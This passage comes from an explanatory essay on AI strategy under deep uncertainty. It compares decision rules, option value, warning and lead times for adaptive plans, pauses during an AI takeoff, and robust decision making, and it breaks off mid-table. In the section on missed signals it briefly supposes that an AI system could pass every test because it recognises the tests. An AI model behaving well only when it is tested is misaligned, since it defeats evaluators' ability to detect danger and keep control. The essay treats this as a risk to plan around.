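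Hankins and colleagues then blocked between 3 and 39 percent of the squares to represent societies that nobody can bring about. The share of ideal-seekers who reached the ideal fell to 67 percent overall, and to 39 percent when about a third of the squares were blocked. For problem-solvers, the overall share fell only to 31 percent. Ideal-seekers who failed reached 37 percent of the ideal's value, compared with 56 percent for problem-solvers who failed.

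Hankins and colleagues describe the version without obstacles as extremely generous to the ideal-seekers, and the second version keeps much of that advantage. Ideal-seekers always know where the highest peak is, and it never moves, so the model leaves out Gaus's main objection. Problem-solvers also have an unrealistic advantage, because they know the exact value of every neighbouring square. The experiment supports the worry about low peaks, but it doesn't show how many low peaks real politics contains.

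### Would a looser goal help?

To justify a sacrifice today, people who plan from an ideal have to show that they know roughly what the ideal is, that society can reach it and that the proposed step leads toward it. Those who plan step by step have to show that the arrangements they are likely to end up with are good enough, or that society could still leave them even if that made things worse for a while.

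Some defenders of ideals promise to revise their goal as they learn. Karl Popper's objection still applies to this more modest approach. If the revised goal lies in another direction, the sacrifices people made for the old one were for nothing.

In an essay for Forethought, a research organisation, on what society should aim for as superintelligence approaches, the philosopher Will MacAskill suggests a different kind of goal. He calls it "viatopia", meaning "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". Society could aim for this without choosing an endpoint, just as a teenager can get a good education without knowing what career to choose, and lost adventurers can head for higher ground. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which has a bad record, and with fixing obvious problems one at a time,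 which could miss threats to humanity's existence. It compares viatopia to the US Constitutional Convention, which agreed on a process that left room for experiment rather than on a particular outcome.

A goal like this eases the dilemma. In the numerical example, being able to turn back cut the required chance of success from 42 to 20 percent, and that flexibility is useful to people with different ideals. But planners still have to judge which features of a society keep good futures open. MacAskill asks, for example, how widely to distribute power and when to make major decisions, and people with different ideals are likely to answer these questions differently.

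Keeping options open also means forgoing some gains. In Gaus's example, a society that stays at 50 so that it can still go either way gives up the 60 it could have had. Some options may also be worth closing. Existential security requires the risk of extinction to stay low, which probably means making certain disasters permanently hard to cause. Planners who want existential security have to decide which freedoms later generations will permanently lose.

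## Decision theory on robust strategies and bold bets

The society in Gaus's example needed at least a 42 percent chance of reaching the ideal to justify a detour towards it. People who can't agree on a probability can't use that calculation. Decision theorists have devised several rules for choosing without agreed probabilities, but these rules often lead to different choices.

### Six rules and an invented example

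In this hypothetical example, a government can race to lead in advanced AI, seek an international halt, or hold a mixed portfolio of both. Its officials give each plan an illustrative score out of 100 in each of three futures.

| Plan | Alignment easy | Alignment hard, slow progress | Alignment hard, fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 90 | 20 | 5 |
| Halt | 55 | 75 | 30 |
| Mix | 70 | 55 | 25 |

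v(a, s) is the score of plan a in future s, and best(s) is the highest score any plan gets in that future. Savage's rule selects the plan with the lowest number, and the other rules select the plan with the highest.

| Rule | Number to calculate for plan a | Racing | Halt | Mix | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | Worst score: minₛ v(a, s) | 5 | 30 | 25 | Halt |
| Savage | Largest regret: maxₛ [best(s) − v(a, s)] | 55 | 35 | 20 | Mix |
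| Hurwicz | α × maxₛ v(a, s) + (1 − α) × minₛ v(a, s), with α = 0.8 | 73 | 66 | 61 | Racing |
| Laplace | Average score: (1/n) × Σₛ v(a, s) over n futures | 38 | 53 | 50 | Halt |
| Starr | Share of probability assignments p on which a has the highest Σₛ p(s) × v(a, s) | 18% | 68% | 14% | Halt |
| Robust satisficing | Share of futures in which v(a, s) ≥ c, with a pass mark c of 50 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | Halt or mix |

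Starr's rule, the "domain criterion", compares plans across every way of dividing 100 percent probability among the possible futures. With three futures, these divisions fill a triangle in which each corner stands for certainty about one future. Each plan has the highest expected score in one part of the triangle, and the rule selects the plan with the largest part.

Wald's rule amounts to assuming that each option will produce its worst possible outcome. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, shows how cautious this is with a choice of envelopes. One holds either $201 or $202, and another holds either $2 or one of several much larger sums, up to $500 million. Someone following Wald's rule would choose the first because it guarantees at least $201.

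Savage's rule also guards against missing a large gain. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) describes it as suited to elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards. Oddly, though, its choice between two plans can depend on a third that nobody would carry out. Suppose the government refuses on principle to race. The best available score in the easy future drops from 90 to 70, so the halt's largest regret falls from 35 to 15. The mix's largest regret is still 20, so the rule now favours the halt over the mix.

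Laplace's rule treats all the futures as equally likely, so its answer depends on how someone lists them. The officials divided the hard futures by speed but left the easy one whole. If they split that one too, with the same scores in both halves, the averages become 51 for racing, 54 for the halt and 55 for the mix, so the mix now wins.

Hurwicz's rule avoids that problem but ignores everything between the best and worst cases. If racing scored 85 instead of 20 in the slow, hard future, its Hurwicz score would still be 73. Racing wins when the optimism weight α is above 0.625, and the halt wins when it is below. The mix can't win at any weight because the halt's best and worst cases are both better.

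These flaws are hard to avoid. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) reconstructs a proof that Leonid Hurwicz published in 1951. The proof starts from four mild requirements: preferences should be consistent, a plan that does better in every future should rank higher, the names of the futures shouldn't matter, and neither should splitting one future into two identical ones. Anyone who accepts all four has to be indifferent between plans with the same best and worst cases. A plan that scores 5, 5 and 90 across three futures would then be as good as one that scores 5, 90 and 90, although the second is better in one future and worse in none. No rule can meet all four requirements and also prefer the second plan.

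Milnor had studied the axioms behind such rules in *Games Against Nature* (1951), written for RAND. *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (2024) cites later work in which Wald's rule, which judges options by their worst case, and Savage's, which judges them by their maximum regret, each follow from natural axioms that can't all hold together. So a planner who reports that the mix "minimises maximum regret" has not given a neutral reason for it, because somebody first had to decide that regret matters more than the worst case.

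### When a bold bet beats a portfolio

Now suppose that anything below 75 counts as failure. The mix fails in all three futures, so a planner who cares only about the chance of success can reject it without knowing which future is most likely. Racing succeeds if alignment is easy, and the halt succeeds if alignment is hard and progress is slow. The planner should choose whichever of these two is more likely to succeed.

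In general, a bet has a better chance of success than a portfolio when

P(only the bet passes) > P(only the portfolio passes).

If the portfolio passes nowhere, the right-hand side is zero, and any bet with some chance of passing is better. Small differences in the pass mark can matter a great deal. At 70, the mix passes in the easy future, just as racing does. At 55, it passes in two futures, as the halt does, while racing passes in only one. (At any mark above 30, every plan fails if alignment is hard and progress is fast. That is a good reason to look for a fourth plan.)

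The engineer Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, makes a similar argument about what he calls the "innovation dilemma", a choice between a familiar option and one that looks better but is much more uncertain. In the simplest case, people know exactly what the familiar option will deliver. If it meets their need, they should keep it. If it doesn't, keeping it is certain to fail, so switching can't lower their chance of success. Either way, they can choose without knowing the odds that the new option will work.

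This gives anyone who is sure that moderate AI policies will fail a reason to act drastically. But it treats all failures as equal. In the fast, hard future, racing scores 5 and the mix scores 25. If 5 means extinction and 25 means a disaster that people could recover from, a pass mark of 75 hides the most important difference in the table. A planner could set a second, lower mark for survival, and the bet might then look much worse.

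Without a pass mark, a planner can compare expected scores. Suppose slow and fast progress are equally likely if alignment is hard. The halt then has the highest expected score when the chance of easy alignment is below about 45 percent, racing when that chance is above 58 percent, and the mix only when it is in between.

Even that narrow range depends on a bonus built into the mix's scores. A simple half-and-half blend of racing and the halt would score 72.5, 47.5 and 17.5. The mix scores slightly less than this blend in the easy future but 7.5 points more in each hard one. Without such a bonus, a portfolio can't have a higher expected score than both of its parts, because an average of two numbers can't exceed the larger one. It can still have a lower maximum regret, as the simple blend does at 27.5, compared with 35 for the halt. People who favour a portfolio therefore need to explain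 either why its parts do better together or why they care about something besides the expected score.

Diminishing returns could make it better to split a budget between plans. Suppose there are two equally likely futures, a different plan works in each, and f(w) is what a plan achieves in its own future with a share w of the budget. If f(w) = √w, returns diminish, and an even split achieves 0.71 in either future, while putting the whole budget into one plan achieves 1 or 0, an average of 0.5. If f(w) = w², returns increase, and the even split achieves only 0.25, while the single plan still averages 0.5.

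A minimum scale is an extreme case of increasing returns. An inspection system for a halt may be nearly worthless until it covers almost every large data centre, because developers could move to uninspected ones. If two plans each need 60 percent of the budget to work at all, splitting it evenly means both fail, whereas the same split would fully fund both if each needed only 40 percent.

Plans can also undercut each other. A government that races while it negotiates a halt may convince its rivals that the negotiations are a trick. If this conflict lowered the mix's scores by 16 points in every future, they would be 54, 39 and 9, and the halt would beat the mix in all three. Plans can help each other too, since alignment research could make both racing and a halt safer.

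The case for diversifying also depends on who is doing it. A foundation that provides one percent of a field's funding can put it all into one plan while the field remains diversified. Ten organisations that each specialise may accomplish more than ten that each do a little of everything, provided they don't all choose the same speciality.

Many independent attempts help when a single success is enough. If five teams each have an independent 20 percent chance of solving a safety problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 percent. Extra teams help much less if all of them would fail for the same reason. Extra attempts are harmful when a single failure is enough to ruin everyone. If five developers each run an independent 5 percent risk of causing a global catastrophe, the combined risk is about 23 percent. So diversification is a better argument for funding many lines of safety research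 than for having many companies build dangerous systems.

### The case for robust satisficing

"Satisficing" means aiming for a result that is good enough rather than the best possible. Robust satisficing means choosing the plan that gives a good enough result over the widest range of futures, or of probability assignments. RAND researchers recommend it for deep uncertainty, and the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad defend it with qualifications in *Tough enough?* (2022).

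They start from a weakness in the orthodox alternative. The philosopher John Broome advises policymakers to make their best guess at the probabilities and maximise expected value. But the plan that is best on that guess may be disastrous on other probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. In the example, an official who puts the chance of easy alignment at 60 percent should race by this rule, because racing has an expected score of 59, against 58 for the mix and 54 for the halt. If the chance is really 30 percent, racing scores 36 and the halt 53, so the official would have accepted a large risk to gain one expected point over the mix.

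This argument rests on intuition rather than results. Mogensen and Thorstad note that these methods are too new for anyone to have observed their long-run effects. Researchers have studied how people use and perceive the tools, but not how decades-long policies turned out.

One of Mogensen and Thorstad's two challenges is that robust satisficing may rely on the probabilities it is supposed to do without. To say that a plan passes in "more" futures, someone has to decide how much each future counts. If all futures count equally, the procedure looks much like Laplace's rule. They point out that an early robustness measure from operations research gives the same ranking as Laplace's rule if every acceptable outcome is worth 1 and every other outcome 0.

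Counting probability assignments instead of futures still leaves the problem of how to weight them. Someone who thinks every point in Starr's triangle is equally likely to be correct can average them all, which gives each future a probability of one third. That person therefore has a definite probability for each future and might as well maximise expected value.

A possible reply is that no point in the triangle is correct. On this view, if the evidence is vague, a rational person's opinion should be vague too, and the whole set of assignments represents that opinion. The share of the set that favours a plan then has nothing to do with the chance that some member of the set is true. Mogensen and Thorstad think this may work, but they admit that writers on deep uncertainty often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct set exists. The reply also doesn't help anyone who counts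 futures, because exactly one future will happen. A planner who reports that a strategy succeeded in 80 percent of simulated futures has therefore made an assumption about how to weight those futures, even if no one calls the weights probabilities.

Their other challenge is why planners should settle for "good enough". Starr's rule is also robust in a sense, but it counts the cases in which a plan is the best, not those in which it is acceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad answer with an analogy to elections, treating each probability assignment as a voter. Under Starr's rule, each voter names one favourite, while under robust satisficing, each approves every plan whose expected score reaches the pass mark.

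When voters can name only one favourite, similar options can split the vote. Suppose negotiators draft four slightly different versions of the halt, and each is the best plan on a quarter of the area where the original was best. Each version then has 17 percent of the triangle, and racing wins with 18 percent. Approval voting avoids this. At a pass mark of 50, the original halt is approved on 64 percent of the triangle, the mix on 54 percent and racing on 27 percent. Close copies of the halt would each keep roughly the same 64 percent.

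The defence works only if the threshold for "good enough" is fixed. RAND researchers usually define "good enough" as low regret, and a plan's regret depends on which other plans are available, as the example of the government that refused to race shows. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend an absolute standard. It also identifies disasters that involve no regret, such as their example of a runaway greenhouse effect that nobody could have prevented.

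The argument from approval voting has two gaps. First, approval voting may be better than naming one favourite without being the best method, and some other methods need no pass mark. Its proponents call this the strongest obstacle to their argument. Second, someone has to choose the pass mark, and the choice can change which plan wins. In the invented example, a mark of 30 favours the halt, which passes in every future, while a mark of 80 favours racing, the only plan that ever reaches it. People who disagree about AI strategy could easily continue their dispute by arguing over the right mark.

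### Info-gap theory and its critics

Ben-Haim's info-gap theory also starts from a requirement but measures robustness differently. Planners make a best estimate of whatever they are unsure about, and then ask how wrong it could be before a plan might miss the requirement. If U(h) contains every value within a distance h of the estimate, the robustness of plan a is

ĥ(a) = max { h : v(a, u) ≥ c for every u in U(h) }.

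Suppose officials estimate a 70 percent chance that alignment is easy, and consider slow and fast progress equally likely if alignment is hard. The table shows how many percentage points below 70 the true chance could be before each plan's expected score fell below the requirement.

| Required expected score | Racing | Halt | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22 | Never drops under | 37 |
| 55 | 15 | Already under | 20 |
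| 60 | 9 | Already under | 3 |

The halt is the most robust plan when the requirement is 50, the mix when it is 55, and racing when it is 60. Ben-Haim calls such a switch a "preference reversal" and regards it as sensible, because the right choice depends on what people need. More ambitious requirements leave less room for error, and here they also favour the boldest plan.

Sniedovich objects that info-gap theory isn't new and proves that it is a special case of Wald's rule, although Ben-Haim had described it as "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". Suppose the planner chooses a plan and a distance h, and nature chooses the worst value within that distance. The planner receives h if the plan still meets the requirement and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who follows Wald's rule in this game chooses exactly the plan that info-gap theory recommends.

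His more damaging objection is that the analysis is local. It covers only the area around the estimate, so the answer stays the same however many other possibilities lie further away. Yet if uncertainty is severe, the estimate is probably poor. Sniedovich gives an example with two investments and a required return of 10. If the estimated values are 16 and 14, the theory's recommended share for the first investment is 60 percent. If both are 20, the share is 50 percent. Other estimates can move it anywhere from nothing to everything, and a deeply uncertain investor has no good reason to trust any one of them.

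Ben-Haim replies that the two methods answer different questions. Planners use Wald's rule to find out how bad the worst case is, which is useful only if they can identify a meaningful worst case. With info-gap theory, they work out how wrong their models can be before the outcome becomes unacceptable, and they can do this even when nobody knows how large the errors might be. If a plan tolerates very large errors, they can be confident in it even if the truth is far from their estimate.

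That is a fair defence of asking the question and is compatible with Sniedovich's proof, but it doesn't really answer the objection about poor estimates. To decide whether a tolerance of 20 percentage points is large, officials need some idea of how far wrong their estimate of 70 percent could be, and under deep uncertainty they don't have one.

*When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* (Ben-Haim, 2011) sets out conditions under which the more robust plan is also more likely to succeed, whatever the probabilities are. The example meets these conditions when the requirement is 55. The mix then passes if the chance of easy alignment is at least 50 percent, while racing needs a chance of about 55 percent, so the mix passes whenever racing does.

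Ben-Haim acknowledges that this doesn't always hold, and a small change to the example shows why. If hard alignment always came with fast progress, the mix would need a 67 percent chance of easy alignment to reach 55, while racing would need only 59 percent. If hard alignment always came with slow progress, the mix would reach 55 whatever the chance of easy alignment, while racing would need a 50 percent chance. Officials who don't know how fast progress will be can't tell which plan is more likely to reach 55.

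Other researchers take positions between the two camps or closer to Sniedovich's. *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (2011) identifies conditions under which info-gap theory and a rule based on the worst expected loss lead to the same choice. It also gives cases in which each method produces an answer that a reasonable person would reject. Hayes and colleagues, in a passage quoted in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013), say that users should explain why the theory should give useful answers in their particular case, rather than simply claim that it handles severe uncertainty. Sniedovich (2022) repeated both objections in a review of a later publication on the theory.

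Sniedovich also suggests repeating the analysis from many different estimates, as a partial remedy. For AI strategy, that would mean starting from a 20 percent chance of easy alignment as well as 70 percent, and varying the speed of progress. At 20 percent, no plan in the example reaches an expected score of 55, so the officials would have to lower their requirement or find a better plan.

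## Formal models of waiting, irreversible harm and reaction time

The rules of decision theory treat a choice as something officials make once, with what they know at the time. Officials who can't decide between racing, a halt and a mix could also wait a year before deciding. Adaptive plans rely on that possibility. They work only if officials learn something while they wait and can still act on it afterwards, and if nobody else settles the matter first.

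### What it is worth to decide later

A government that keeps a forest can still clear it for farmland next year, but it can't get a cleared forest back. Keeping the forest therefore has an extra value, because it lets people choose after they know more. Economists first worked out this idea for wilderness, in Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974). They call this value "option value", or "quasi-option value" in environmental work.

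Suppose a government has to decide whether to release an AI system that nobody could withdraw afterwards. The system has a 70 percent chance of being beneficial, which is worth +100, and a 30 percent chance of being harmful, which is worth −200. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10, so the release would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

If the government waits one period and learns the truth, it will deploy only a beneficial system. With later gains discounted by a factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 = 63 points. The option value is the 53 points by which this exceeds the value of deploying immediately. Waiting avoids an expected loss of 60 points from the harmful case but reduces the expected gain from the beneficial case by 7.

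Waiting is only worthwhile if the government might learn something, though. If r is the chance that it learns the truth during the wait, waiting is worth 9 + 54r. With no chance of learning, waiting is worth 9, slightly less than deploying now. Any chance above about 2 percent makes waiting better, because the possible harm is so large. OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes the same point about delay in general, which gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty.

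Few studies estimate how large option value is in practice. The OECD cites Bulte and colleagues (2002), who found that uncertainty justified keeping more of Costa Rica's tropical forest, but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forest's benefits to other countries.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

In the example, the government learns simply because time passes. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make a similar assumption and conclude that an economy should adopt a risky new technology gradually, speeding up only once people are fairly sure no disaster is coming. They also find that a faster-growing technology should usually spread more slowly if the potential damage is large, because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, while the loss from a short delay is small compared with the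 long-run gains.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by assuming that people discover harms only through use. Suppose a system brings benefits of 10 per period and has a 40 percent chance of also causing damage of 30 per period. Deploying it everywhere for one period has an expected value of −2 but reveals whether the damage is real. If the government can then withdraw a harmful system, the next period adds 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 5.4, where 0.9 is the discount factor. The total is 3.4, so deployment is worthwhile. If the government can't withdraw the system, the total is −3.8 and it should not deploy it.

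Gans also shows that a partial rollout can make sense even when nobody can reverse it. In his model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that uses the system. If the chance of damage in the example were 34 percent, it would be best to deploy first to about 48 percent of the economy.

Both kinds of learning exist for AI. Researchers can discover in a laboratory that a system helps people make weapons, but they may not find out how it affects employment until many firms use it. Learning by use does not help with a disaster that leaves nobody able to respond. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, recommends small trials before a full commitment but cautions that a sequence of decisions counts as a real option only if the possible loss is bounded.

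*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning through both time and use. It studies an "adaptive speed limit", in which a regulator caps how far a developer may scale up a technology in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. The paper proves that no other rule gives society a better worst-case result across all the things a developer might privately learn. A developer that goes slower than the cap keeps open the option of stopping at a lower level, which benefits society too. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the rule halfway through. These results are good support for adaptive rules, but the model has only one developer and a regulator that can enforce the cap.

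### Irreversibility on both sides

The example treats deployment as the irreversible step, so uncertainty favours caution. But protective policies can be irreversible too. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that a power company can't recover money spent on equipment to clean its emissions, which is a reason to wait for better evidence. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, though, which is a reason to act early. Pindyck cites work by Charles Kolstad showing that when both effects are present, uncertainty can either raise or lower the best level of emissions today.

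A simple version shows what the answer depends on. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, c the unrecoverable cost of a safeguard, and h the lasting harm that a real danger would do during the wait. Acting now costs c for certain. Waiting to find out costs p × (h + c), since the government then pays for the safeguard only if it needs it. Waiting is cheaper when

(1 − p) × c > p × h.

With p = 0.3 and c = 20, the government should wait if h is below about 47 and act if it is above. The case for delay is weaker when the unrecoverable cost is low, as with an AI treaty that countries could easily leave or an inspection service that would be useful anyway. A ban that permanently broke up research teams would need better evidence to justify it.

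### When a rival may move first

Waiting is less attractive if someone else can act in the meantime. Suppose a less careful rival may deploy its own system during the wait. This would take the decision out of the government's hands, and its expected value is −50. If the chance of this is q, waiting is worth

(1 − q) × 63 − q × 50 = 63 − 113q.

The value of waiting falls below 10, the value of deploying now, once q exceeds about 47 percent. An agreement that cut the rival's chance, q, from 60 to 30 percent would raise the value of waiting from about −5 to 29, so the government should then wait.

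The calculation assumes that deploying first stops the rival from deploying. If the rival were just as likely to deploy whether or not the government waited, and its harm simply added to the total, the expected loss from the rival would be the same in both cases. Waiting would then still be better by 53 points. People who argue for racing therefore have to show that winning would stop others from deploying.

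*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe would harm every competitor equally, whoever caused it. Each competitor then counts the same expected harm whether it deploys early or waits, so even an enormous risk gives nobody a reason to delay. In the paper's "suicide region", competitors deploy early even though they expect a net loss from doing so. But the harm cancels out only if waiting does not reduce the chance of catastrophe. If one country's restraint leads its rival to hurry less, the size of the risk matters again.

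Rivalry also affects which triggers are useful. In *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (2024), firms that can pre-empt one another get no option value from a simple rule such as "invest when the price reaches this level", but more reactive strategies can preserve some of it. By analogy, a developer that promises to wait for a fixed capability level may encourage others to get there first, whereas a promise that depends on what the others do could hold.

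In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much a race might shorten the "takeoff period", which runs from fully automated software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, but a common rule on how much computing power they devote to research would stretch it to 69 months. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 provides for safety audits but does not limit speed. It does not slow the race in the model, because each company still gains as much by hurrying.

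### Warning time and lead time

Even without a rival, an adaptive plan fails if the signal comes too late. Suppose a danger doubles every d months and planners set the trigger at a fraction f of the dangerous level. The warning time is then

W = d × log₂(1/f).

With the trigger at one eighth, three doublings remain, so the warning lasts 3d months. The plan works if the warning is at least as long as the response's lead time, which is 18 months in this table.

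| Doubling time | Warning from a trigger at 1/8 | Result | Trigger needed for 18 months' warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 21 months | In time, with 3 months to spare | About 1/6 |
| 4 months | 12 months | 6 months late | About 1/23 |
| 1 month | 3 months | 15 months late | About 1/262,000 |

The three spare months in the top row could easily disappear. If officials test for the danger only twice a year, they may learn up to six months late that it has passed the trigger, and slow reporting of incidents would shorten the warning further. Growth may also speed up. If the first doubling took seven months and each later one took a third less time than the one before, three doublings would take less than 15 months. Dutch water planners, for comparison, look for signals that leave enough time to prepare and build.

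*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario like this, based on the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than measurements. The takeoff period again lasts 18 months, and the monthly hazard, roughly the chance per month of permanently losing control of AI, rises about 250-fold. Three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months. After 13 months the hazard passes a ceiling of about 5 percent a month, then doubles roughly once a month. A trigger set at that ceiling would leave less than five months for a response, so an 18-month response would have to begin before the takeoff period did.

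### Missed signals, false alarms and silence

Planners can get more warning by setting the trigger earlier, but early signs are usually less reliable. Suppose a danger has a 20 percent chance of being real, and missing a real one causes a loss of 100. The table compares two triggers and leaves out any loss from responding to real dangers.

| Trigger | Real dangers caught | False alarms when there is no danger | Expected loss if a false alarm costs 10 | Expected loss if it costs 30 |
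|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90% | 40% | 5.2 | 11.6 |
| Late | 60% | 10% | 8.8 | 10.4 |

The early trigger is better as long as the loss from a false alarm is below 25. But only 36 percent of its alarms are real, so people may stop taking it seriously. Mengesha (2026) warns in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that false positives damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while false negatives let harm build up unnoticed. It therefore makes sense to attach light, reversible responses to early triggers, such as extra testing, and to keep more burdensome ones for stronger evidence.

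Some hazards may give no usable signal. An AI system could behave well in every test because it recognises the tests. Dangerous abilities may also appear abruptly. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) explain in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that a model's overall training performance improves fairly predictably with scale, but its specific abilities remain hard to predict.

A clean test result is more reassuring when the test is more likely to catch harmful systems. If the chance of harm is 30 percent and a test would catch 80 percent of harmful systems, a clean result lowers that chance to about 8 percent. If the test would catch only 10 percent of them, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 28 percent. A plan that treats both results as permission to continue relies too heavily on the weaker test.

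### When the warning is too short

If the warning is shorter than the lead time, planners can set earlier triggers, prepare the response beforehand, slow the process down, or act without waiting for a signal. As the warning table shows, earlier triggers soon stop helping. When a danger doubles every month, planners would have to react while it was still below a hundred-thousandth of the dangerous level, when they probably couldn't distinguish it from noise.

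Preparation shortens the lead time. Suppose drafting laws, signing contracts and training inspectors takes 12 of the 18 months. A government that does this in advance needs only six months after the signal, which is enough when the danger doubles every four months. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their if-then plans for specified scenarios. A public authority would look for gaps and overlaps in these plans before a crisis. Mengesha argues that the short time available to respond to AI crises makes it undesirable or infeasible to build this capacity through experience, as the nuclear and public health systems did.

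Slowing takeoff gives every response more time. If Gan's common rule lengthened every phase of takeoff by the same factor, a doubling time of one month would become nearly four months, and a trigger at one eighth would give more than 11 months' warning instead of three.

Gan distinguishes the hazard of running the current model, which continues during a pause, from the hazard of moving to a stronger one, which stops. A pause therefore reduces risk only if safety research during it removes more future danger than the current model adds. In the scenario, an extra month at the start of takeoff reduces risk if safety research continues at its usual share of computing power. After about month 16, an extra month increases risk, because the current model is already dangerous and little future danger remains to prevent.

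This favours acting early. A 12-month pause at the start, with computing power moved from capability research to safety research, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. If stronger models made safety research up to three times as productive and half of the early knowledge went out of date, the best time to start would be around month nine. Starting at once would still cut the probability by 45 percentage points, compared with 48 for starting at the best time.

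These reductions depend heavily on the assumed productivity of safety research. Gan chose a value to match the AI Futures Project's judgment that a regulatory regime with about a year of delay would lower the risk to 40 percent. If safety research is much less productive than assumed, an early pause will achieve much less.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Acting early means acting with less knowledge. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harms. By the time they understand the harms, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the motor car, which a British royal commission examined early in the twentieth century. The commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from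 unsurfaced roads.

Kolt and colleagues see the same difficulty in AI, where it may be too late to intervene by the time people properly understand its effects. They compare this to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best before anyone has complete information. They conclude that policymakers should be able to act early and on a large scale, and should keep adjusting their rules afterwards.

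Control is sometimes possible despite the dilemma, depending on how quickly knowledge grows and how quickly control declines. Suppose the chance of choosing the right rule is 40 percent in the first year, 70 percent in the third and 90 percent in the fifth, while the share of the harm that the right rule can still prevent falls from 90 to 50 to 10 percent. If a wrong rule prevents no harm, the expected share prevented is 36, 35 and 9 percent. Waiting until the third year barely reduces the harm prevented, but waiting until the fifth reduces it by three quarters.

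Planners can also learn sooner by running limited trials, and keep control for longer by favouring technologies that people can easily modify or withdraw. Collingridge recommended decisions that people could easily correct if they turned out to be wrong. His dilemma is a poor argument for fixing an end state early, because planners would have to choose it when they know least.

### Does a sudden takeoff defeat adaptive planning?

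In a sudden takeoff, AI would go from matching human experts to far surpassing them within months or even weeks. Planners might have no time to watch signposts, discuss them and change course. This objection to adaptive planning is correct if the only protection is a treaty that governments start negotiating after a warning, because the negotiations would take longer than the warning allows.

But choosing an end state doesn't shorten lead times either. An inspection system that takes 18 months to build will take 18 months whether planners derived it from an end state or listed it as a response to a trigger. In Gan's scenario, the last model's hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it nearly six times. This takes at least 17 months with all computing power devoted to safety. At most 30 months are available, because a rival would catch up after about a year's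 delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no plan of any kind can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

End-state planners may have an advantage if they start building straight away instead of waiting for a signal. That is a good argument for acting in advance, but adaptive planners can do this too, because an adaptive plan begins with actions that need no trigger. A shared goal, even a fairly general one, could also save time when something happens that no prepared plan covers, since people wouldn't have to argue about what they were trying to achieve.

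A sudden takeoff also makes it more dangerous to commit to the wrong end state. If planners commit to a single international AI project and then find that they can't control its system, a slow takeoff might give them years to change course, but a sudden one might give them no time. A sudden takeoff removes much of the appeal of adaptive planning too. In the extreme case, an adaptive plan consists only of its first actions and any responses prepared in advance, and planners have to choose both using the imperfect rules of decision theory.

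Nobody knows in advance how sudden the takeoff will be, but planners can learn something about its likely speed, for instance from measurements of how much AI is already accelerating AI research. AI could also shorten some lead times. If it made safety research three times as fast, an 18-month project would take six months. But a legislature that needs 18 months to pass a law would probably still need about that long, so governments that expect to need new legal powers should seek them before any trigger.

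## Computer experiments with robust decision making

Gan's estimate of what an early pause would achieve depends on the productivity of safety research, which nobody can measure yet. In robust decision making, the method used in RAND's water and terrorism insurance studies, an analyst runs the model on hundreds or thousands of guesses instead of defending one best guess, then uses the cases where a plan fails to design a better plan.

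### Doubts about combat models

Lempert, in the handbook on deep uncertainty, traces the method to RAND's work on combat simulations in the early 1980s. Analysts kept adding detail to models of a war with the Soviet Union, although there had been no such war to check the models against. In the 1982 Falklands War, a British submarine sank the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano*, and the Argentine surface fleet then stayed close to home for the rest of the war. A simulation could have modeled the range and accuracy of every weapon correctly and still failed to predict that decision.

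The analysts therefore needed other uses for models that couldn't predict. James Hodges listed some in a 1991 paper, *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*. One is to test a plan with every doubtful assumption set against it. If the plan still works, the doubts don't matter. Steven Bankes, also at RAND, named the wider practice "exploratory modelling" in 1993. An exploratory modeller runs many versions of a model, each based on a guess about the system, to learn what would follow if that guess were true, whereas most modellers try to put everything they know about the system into a single model. Robust decision making combines exploratory modelling with scenarios, decision analysis and assumption-based planning, a military method for finding the assumptions that must hold for a plan to succeed.

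### The steps in a small example

Analysts begin by sorting the elements of the problem into four categories, labeled X, L, R and M. The table shows these categories for the carbon study described below and for an invented problem that uses the warning times from the last section. In the invented problem, planners want to know whether their response to a growing AI danger will arrive in time.

| | Meaning | Invented example | Carbon study |
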